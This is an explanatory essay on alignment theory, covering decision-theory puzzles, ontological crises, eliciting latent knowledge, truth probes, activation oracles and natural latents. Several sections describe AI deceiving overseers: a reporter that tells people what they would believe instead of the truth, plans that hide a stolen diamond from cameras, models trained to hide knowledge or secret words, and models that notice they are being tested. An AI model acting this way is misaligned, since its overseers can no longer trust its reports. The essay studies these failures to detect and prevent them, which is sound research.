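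Forced exploration makes the agent occasionally act at random, so it eventually takes the $10 and finds that it gets $10. Random erasures serve the same purpose for an oracle's answers. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could learn to expect different results from exploratory actions than from ordinary ones.

The method fails when others react to what the agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and won't hire anyone who would steal. A random theft may pay well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or forgives it as an anomaly. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable, although it wouldn't have been hired if it habitually stole.

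Two copies of an agent can fail in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both usually cooperate, and each explores independently in one round out of a hundred. An agent that defects while exploring nearly always meets a cooperator and gets 3, so both copies learn to defect. Each then gets 1, and neither returns to cooperating, because an agent that cooperates while the other defects gets 0. If a shared random draw made them explore together, they would learn that joint cooperation gives each 2 and joint defection gives each 1. As with competing oracles, no single developer can arrange such a draw.

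Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once. But an agent that never explores may hold false beliefs forever. Meulemans and colleagues note that if an agent is convinced that any change in its behavior will bring disaster, it never changes and so never finds out that it was wrong.

Oesterheld and colleagues make the testing more selective. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit. The prediction in "Take the $10 and get $10" is always correct, so the agent must eventually accept that hypothesis. In the rigged offer above, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2. The theory avoids the undefined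 counterfactual because it never assigns a value to an option the agent didn't take. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, over a series of decisions, so they imply little about a choice that an AI makes once.

### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

Another response is the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* states the rule for this case as taking the $10 if the agent proves that it will take the $5.

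This rule blocks the spurious proof. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, it could combine the two results to prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10 immediately, so the agent would have proved something false from its axioms. If the axioms are sound, the agent will therefore never find a proof that taking the $10 pays 0, provided that it searches long enough when it applies the rule.

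The rule fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Otherwise, crossing is safe and worthwhile. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion. It would cross only if it had also proved something incompatible, such as that it doesn't cross. Its axioms would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore doesn't cross, although its axioms are consistent and the bridge is safe. *pitfalls with proofs* discusses which agents are vulnerable to spurious proofs of this kind.

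The rule also fits badly with the aim of provable reliability. If an agent that follows the rule proves that it will never take a certain dangerous action, it will take that action, so it must be kept from finding such a proof. Its designers may still have one, but their proof must rest on stronger axioms than the agent's or be too long for the agent's search to find.

Scott Garrabrant suggested using proof length to tell real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent and a universe for which this test classifies an intuitively spurious consequence as real.

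### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that, unlike ordinary probability theory, can describe an agent that is still working out what it will do. It works like a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. The traders are programs that look for patterns, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

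The market handles self-reference well. An example is the statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents". Traders buy if the price is clearly below 80 cents, since the statement is then true, and sell if it is clearly above. As the market learns how such statements work, their prices get so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side they will fall on.

A logical inductor can also learn that two machines working on the same sum will agree before it has done the sum itself, so it gives a usable meaning to logical dependence. (Another approach presumes that mathematical quantities are independent until someone finds a connection.)

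It is much less clear what such an agent should believe about an action it won't take. Suppose a trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the bet is called off. The trader loses nothing even if the bet was silly, so no losses correct the price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) concedes that logical inductors may not have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, which are suppositions that contradict logic, and that logical induction is not a method for making decisions. An agent could combine it with forced exploration, but the security guard's problem would then return.

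### Changing the output of a computation

Functional decision theory was designed for cases like that of the two copies. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. Everything that depends on this output would change too, including the behavior of any copy. The two copies therefore compare 2 with 1 and cooperate. Cheryl's potassium level doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, so she can eat her banana.

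Yudkowsky and Soares write the choice as the action a that maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

where V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's beliefs, x its observations, and G a graph of what depends on what. This is Pearl's intervention applied to the function's output. In the five-and-ten problem, the graph says that the payment follows the output, so setting the output to 10 gives a payment of 10.

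The result here depends entirely on the graph, which someone has to supply. Experiments can reveal causal arrows, but no experiment can make a fixed function return a different result for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what depends on a function's result is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They would like an operator that updates an agent's beliefs as if a false mathematical statement were true, but they don't know how to define one.

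In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill points to an argument that the probabilities functional decision theory requires can't exist, because any probability function must assign probability 1 to all logical facts and whatever follows from them. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that the agent may reinterpret its own logical terms under a false supposition, while the theorist who describes it keeps the ordinary rules of probability. This seems to answer the formal objection, but Kocurek admits that someone still has to say which reinterpretations are reasonable.

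The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which might be true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because anyone who predicts the agent has a model of its actual function. The agent would also have to imagine that model giving a different answer, which is the same impossible supposition. This objection works only if the agent knows which function it is running.

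### Does ignorance dissolve the problem?

Sceptics say that no realistic agent has that kind of knowledge. Its model of itself is incomplete, it can't be certain that its hardware works, and it usually can't predict a decision before making it. Taking the $10 is therefore an ordinary possibility for the agent. Kocurek reaches a similar conclusion about people, who rarely know what algorithm they use, but he thinks the problem may remain for artificial agents that can access their source code.

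Demski and Garrabrant reply that the spurious proof still works if the agent is somewhat uncertain. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can repeat the whole argument on the assumption that it does. They regard the example as a sign that nobody understands how agents evaluate actions, even when everything about the world is known, rather than as a prediction that intelligent machines will get stuck with the $5.

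An agent may also learn what it will decide. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent whose hypotheses include the true universe eventually predicts its own behavior correctly, so its other actions come to have a probability near zero. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that self-prediction can also interfere with learning. They study a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis and prefers simple ones. Their version predicts its actions and observations as one sequence. If an adversary picks the actions, the agent can fail to learn even a world that only repeats its last action. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world.

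Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether their agent would ever choose such harmful actions by itself. They prefer an older approach based on reflective oracles, which let an agent's hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. (They leave aside more radical theories, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.)

Doubts about whether this work will help with real systems are harder to answer. Rice and Manheim report Daniel Dewey's criticism that similar theories, such as AIXI, don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and Paul Christiano's suspicion that the details of good reasoning are messy. The sceptics are probably right about how trained systems will handle the five-and-ten problem. A system that has learned from many examples what money buys doesn't need to prove anything about itself before taking the larger bill.

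However, keeping an agent ignorant of its own program doesn't solve the problem of copies. Two instances of one model will tend to make the same choice even if neither knows its own program, and a developer who treats their choices as independent will misjudge what they do together. Ignorance is also hard to rely on for designers who want guarantees, because if they can prove what their agent will do, a sufficiently capable agent with the same code and axioms can probably prove it too.

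## Getting an AI to report what it knows in human terms

An agent could reason perfectly about its own choices and still pursue the wrong thing, because someone has to state its goal in terms of its model of the world. Suppose programmers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and they build its model out of classical atoms. Each atom is a record containing its element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. To measure diamond, the AI counts the carbon records whose lists contain exactly four other carbon records.

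This works until the AI learns nuclear physics and replaces its model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model contains no type-6 records, so the count is zero whatever the AI does. A person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem.

The AI could ask its programmers what to do, but it may also be unable to identify them. If its goal describes programmers as things made of classical atoms, nothing in its new model fits that description. Rewarding the AI for camera images of diamonds would avoid this problem, since the camera's signal stays the same when the AI's model of physics changes, but the AI could then get the reward by putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

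### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for the situation where an agent's goal no longer makes sense in its own model. He proposed a way to resolve the crisis for very small models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a table T that gives the probability of moving between states after each action, and a table A that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

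Let φ be a map that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and asks for four approximate matches:

- ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The first condition means that one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The conditions on A mean that corresponding states should look alike to the agent.

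De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map that matches each end to the same end of the old corridor. The new middle square corresponds to the two old inner squares with probability about one half each. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

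De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method is also seriously limited because it uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose the old model distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake, but the two look the same and respond to every action in the same way. A map that swaps them scores as well as the correct map, even though the agent's owner values only the real diamond.

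A philosophy thesis by Pärnpuu (2016), *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that people have been treating several problems of very different difficulty as one. Some changes of model only alter the level of detail:

- **Bridge laws** connect some pairs of concepts directly. Heat, for instance, is the motion of molecules. These are the easiest cases.
- **Multiple realizability** means that one concept corresponds to many different things at the lower level. Two people can both be in pain while their brains do different things, so no single law covers every case.
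- **Incommensurable** theories have no direct translation. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but an agent would have to understand both theories to know what to do with a goal stated in terms of Newton's mass.

Other changes alter the context. Suppose an AI chooses everyday tasks by how much they improve the world it knows about. When it learns astronomy, driving someone to work starts to look worthless, and its owners would want it to ignore the wider universe. But a language system that has only handled letters should use punctuation once it discovers it. The two discoveries differ only in what the designers intended. Pärnpuu suggests keeping whichever model achieves the goal better, which works only if the measure of success still applies after the change.

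The division is useful, and it suggests that diamond is one of the easier goals, since "a nucleus with six protons" is a good bridge law. But a bridge law connects two concepts that someone has already found. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a large neural network, so even an easy translation may be hard to start.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI to report what it knows in human language, rather than how to express a human goal in terms of the AI's model. The paper's example is a vault full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI called the predictor receives some video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to them.

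Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or leave the camera showing an old recording, and the predicted video would look perfect. Adding cameras would help until the search found a plan that made the footage from all of them look perfect. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

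Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious approach is to train it on cases where people are certain of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator searches those positions for the diamond and checks whether it is in the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

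| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can confidently label only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the reporters get the same training score. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes. The Scientist AI's variables for whether a claim is true have the same ambiguity.

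Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the problem of finding how the predictor's model corresponds to the human one, when both are probabilistic networks and some correspondence exists. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's thinking match no concept that people would recognize, and least about a clean change of physics. Such mismatches should be rare if different minds tend to converge on the same concepts, as researchers on natural latents hope. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

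Work on getting an AI to report what it knows has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on clear examples instead. One sign that an AI knows a fact is that part of its computation tracks the fact and the AI performs well because of this. Another is that the best output would have been very different if the fact had been different, so even this informal test uses a counterfactual.

### Three ways to favour honesty, and how they fail

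The research proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, because Christiano and colleagues want one that works however capable AI becomes.

The builder might first try to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

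The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all one hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator but fails later, when the AI uses a weakness that depends on physics no human knows. The builder can have AI assistants teach people more science first, but training may discover facts about the world more efficiently than any process that leaves people understanding them. The builder could even search for the model that would make people's own predictions as accurate as possible. That model might have no variable for "diamond", which brings back the original problem.

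Another approach is to penalize complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty should favor the translator as long as the predictor's model is fairly simple. But the human view has a fixed size, and the predictor's model can keep growing. If that model describes a room as a set of physical fields, the dictionary entry for "person" could be longer than the entire human simulator.

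The third method penalizes reporters for reading late parts of the predictor's computation and for doing a lot of computation of their own. A simulator has to read that far because it needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. A translator can stop earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed what happened to the diamond.

The breaker describes a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can infer either what is true or what people will believe can therefore answer "yes" before the translator can answer. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

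In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center, which had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, then invited outsiders to submit their own in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Its later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, says the group no longer pursues most of the approaches in the original report. It now favours mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

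These counterexamples show that dishonest reporters are possible, but give little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues concede that the simplest method might work in practice.

### Looking for truth inside language models

Most experiments try to find out whether a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) indicate that a statement is true. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability of truth. If the probe gives p to one copy and q to the other, training minimizes

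(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. If the prompt mentions someone who agrees with one of the answers, "this person agrees" is also true of one copy and false of the other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites a similar critique from 2023, that the method often finds another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

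In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this is by comparing several kinds of probe and prompt on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels. Another trained a probe to decide which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with known answers, and then applied it to harder tasks.

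In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to school math problems after the researchers added an irrelevant feature. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points. Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

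A second difficulty is that real data are often lopsided. Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a harmless sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with the larger model, which is surprisingly good given how little that task resembles detecting malicious commands, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

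Finally, they mixed the math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions, but every method's scores were about equally confident for both. Combining probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems.

The scoring even favored the unsupervised probes. A probe can separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which, so the researchers used whichever labeling gave the better score. On the other hand, they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and the Llama models date from 2024. A stronger model might represent truth more prominently, but it might do the same with people's opinions.

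### Asking one model about another

A probe answers one question, but *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer any question in plain English about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the original model with some extra training, and researchers feed it an activation in place of ordinary text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such an oracle to check whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and ask the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". They ask with the two words in each order, in case the oracle is biased towards whichever comes last.

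Oracles can recover facts that a model learned in training and that don't appear in the text it is processing, which is evidence that they read the activations and don't just guess from context. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make an oracle unable to detect the concepts it is supposed to report. The researchers had trained the oracle on activations from models that had learned to use a secret word internally without disclosing it, hoping this would make it better at reading such models.

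An oracle is a reporter in Christiano's sense, since it is trained on questions whose answers someone knows. The ambiguity between translating and simulating therefore applies to it too. In Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (2026), one part describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Comparing the reconstruction with the original provides a check that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean, because the two parts could in principle learn a private code.

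Another idea is to let a model extrapolate from poor supervision to good. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how reliable each one is, and in deployment asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work, but the training range can't include an evaluator who knows everything the model knows. The model could extrapolate either to a perfectly honest answer or to the answer an extremely careful human would accept, and the vault example shows how these can differ.

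### Questions nobody can check

Researchers can score these experiments because they know the answers. The math problems have known solutions. *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions and models that other researchers trained to give wrong answers while retaining the right ones internally, and counts how often its method recovers the right ones. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the experimenters planted the secrets in a single round of training. That paper warns that real secrets may arise differently, and that an ordinary conversation might have uncovered the planted ones.

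Canavan and colleagues imitate human ignorance by withholding labels from the methods. This sensibly tests whether a method can do without labels, but it can't distinguish a translator from a simulator of well-informed people, because the two give the same answers on school math. Using a model trained to answer wrongly doesn't help, since an informed person would still give the right answer.

The tests therefore don't cover the cases that matter most, where the model knows something that people could not have found out. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalize reasonably well with limited supervision, but it still describes questions that humans can't verify as the primary challenge. Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because a method that confuses truth with political leaning on statements people can check is unlikely to do better on statements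 they can't. A method that passes may still fail later, and Canavan and colleagues point out that people might not notice.

### Can a translator know when to stop?

There is also an argument that a fully automatic and perfectly safe translator would be too good to be true. The forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* imagines a method that receives a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have judged correctly. The method always finds a reporter with two properties. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. One could then repeat the method:

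1. Train a predictor and find a reporter for the current easy set.
2. Add the new cases in which the reporter answered "yes", since those answers are certain to be right.
3. Train another predictor and start again with the larger set.

If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process stops only when no unsettled cases remain. By then, a small set of plain factual answers would have produced a system that can apply human concepts to situations unlike anything people have seen.

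According to the post, this is implausible because how a concept extends to new cases depends on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because the molecules in ordinary food would have the wrong handedness for it. By contrast, a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, and nobody objects to a dog that has merely turned around. To know that "healthy" shouldn't extend to the mirrored dog, the system would need to know what people want for their dogs, and the training answers contained nothing about that.

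Arbital makes a related point about carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An AI that had only known about whole atoms would have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because its old definition doesn't settle the question. People face a similar question about how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human ones.

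The argument isn't a proof, because the post doesn't show that the repeated process would reach every case, and new predictors might stop being useful much earlier. The argument also requires the guarantee to be absolute, or nearly so. If each round had an independent 1% chance of a wrong "yes", the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be 37%. According to the post, a weaker guarantee would probably lead to the same conclusion, but because errors accumulate, a merely reliable translator probably couldn't extrapolate very far by repetition.

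One commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* thinks the repetition is unnecessary. If two possible worlds have the same answers to every easy case but different answers to some hard one, the training data can't reveal which world the system is in, so a safe reporter must answer "no" to the hard case. This argument seems cleaner, and it shows that a solution has to add some assumption, perhaps about simplicity, that makes one of the two worlds more likely.

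Other commenters object that the post shifts from cases that have a clear answer to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. Christiano and colleagues ask for honest answers only in the clear cases. A reporter could say "unclear" in the others, and a planner could avoid them. For example, a diamond maximiser that was unsure about carbon-14 could use carbon-12.

This reply works for the vault, where many cases are clear but hidden from the people watching. However, it requires the reporter to recognize unclear cases. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would examine the mirrored dog, find every organ in order, and label it healthy without hesitation.

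## Finding concepts that humans and AIs share

A reporter trained on people's answers may learn to report what they would have believed anyway. Wentworth's plan, called retargeting the search, doesn't depend on such answers. If an AI already has an internal concept for something people would want it to pursue, researchers could find that concept and make it the target of the AI's planning.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he makes two assumptions. One is that natural abstraction holds, so the AI shares people's concepts and has one for human values, say, or for what its user intends. The other is that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for plans to achieve almost any goal. Researchers would then:

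1. find the concept inside the AI;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search so that it looks for plans that achieve what the concept stands for.

Wentworth admits that the first step is probably more like writing a description in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Researchers might also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, because the AI could become dangerous if they waited. He wouldn't try the current plan on a superintelligence, because someone still has to choose the target, and a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

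Finding shared concepts is attractive because developers would not have to rely on training to give the AI the goal they meant to reward. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth gives ordinary training on human ratings roughly a 10% chance of working, although he expects AIs to have the right concepts. People who rate answers make systematic mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes.

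Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that trained systems will contain a search that anyone can redirect to a new goal. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves quickly because it uses shortcuts that apply only to winning. Most of them would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that a general search can produce its own shortcuts by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide between any two points. He also points out that people constantly redirect themselves to new goals. Over two years, one colleague's tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas.

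One critic came to accept that a trained system could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialized. The plan also needs very good tools for reading an AI's internals. Other safety methods can get some use from poor tools, but a concept that has only been partly identified can't usefully be made the AI's goal.

### What human values refer to

Researchers looking for a concept need to know what would count as finding it, and *The Pointers Problem*, also by Wentworth, explains why this is difficult. It models a person as an agent who maximizes expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in that causal model are latent, such as the trees, cars and other people that the person infers from the light reaching their eyes. The person's values concern these inferred things. Someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it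 is.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person doesn't rank that world any lower. In another, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It has learned what makes a world look good to the person, which is different from what the person cares about.

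An AI can't fully learn what people value by watching how they behave, because people care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and none of their choices can reveal how much. Asking people to rank the AI's actions also fails, because they can't foresee all the effects. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's.

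The AI should therefore aim at the real things, but the person's latent variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The pointers problem is to determine which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its errors, but a better model may contain nothing that the person's values refer to. Research on eliciting latent knowledge mostly assumes that some correspondence exists, while Wentworth also asks when one does.

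Trees are a more promising case than ghosts. There are many trees, and examining one reveals something about the others, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, to explain those parts. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that its value can be worked out from the value of his. The guarantee must hold whatever model Bob uses, as long as his latent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

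The theorem uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region.

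If both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose the value of Bob's latent is fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still always agree because Alice's latent is natural. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

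In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which gives redundancy.

If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. (The result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit.) The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediating latent is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty that remains about the redundant latent after someone sees only one of the parts. If Λ approximately mediates and Λ′ is approximately redundant, then

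H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation.

### A coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂. X₁ and X₂ are strongly connected, since if X₁ has 700 heads, X₂ will probably have about 700 too. But if Carol already knew the bias, seeing X₁ would not help her predict X₂. The bias therefore mediates exactly, and ε_med is 0.

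Suppose Alice has a cruder concept, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first half. Someone who saw only the second half could nearly always guess correctly, because the two halves have the same majority about 98% of the time. They differ mainly when the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that person's remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept. (The true figure is about 0.04.) The same limit applies to an agent who describes the coin by how its metal is distributed, provided that this description also makes the two halves independent.

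Alice's concept is easy to translate, but it isn't a natural latent because it fails mediation badly. The two halves share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than 1 of them. For example, the majority can't distinguish a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from one that lands heads 95% of the time. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth captures most of the shared information, but seeing one half then leaves about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. More flips would allow finer rounding, but the trade-off would remain.

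The size of the parts also matters. Two single flips have no interesting natural latent. They are correlated, since they match two times out of three, but neither flip reveals the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two groups of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations, because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

### What the theorem takes for granted

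The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. This is a serious restriction for alignment, because a powerful AI is useful largely when it predicts things that people can't. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, the AI foresees the effects of tampering that nobody watching would suspect. The theorem gives no guarantee about predictions that people and the AI don't share.

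In practice, predictions also agree only approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. Under a mild condition, two such models with identical predictions must have the same final-layer representations, up to a linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when the predictions are only nearly identical. Across the pairs of models they construct, the standard measure of difference between the two models' predictions falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between their representations never rises above 0.001.

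They saw a milder version in two image classifiers that performed about equally well. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The average correlation between their representations was 0.55. These classifiers had only two dimensions for arranging ten kinds of object, and in separate tests wider networks were more alike.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, since one can find the trucks in both classifiers. The theorem implies that a translation exists, but it may be complicated, and a researcher who tries only simple translations may miss it.

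Both agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Temperature is redundant across two regions of a gas, but not if X₁ is the positions of all the molecules in an ideal gas and X₂ is their velocities. The temperature can't be inferred from the positions, so it is no longer a natural latent. Someone has to choose the division, and that choice is already a step towards an ontology. This fits awkwardly with Wentworth's principle "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He means that the subject matter determines which divisions work, and that researchers are wrong to treat single neurons as the units of meaning just because neurons are easy to measure.

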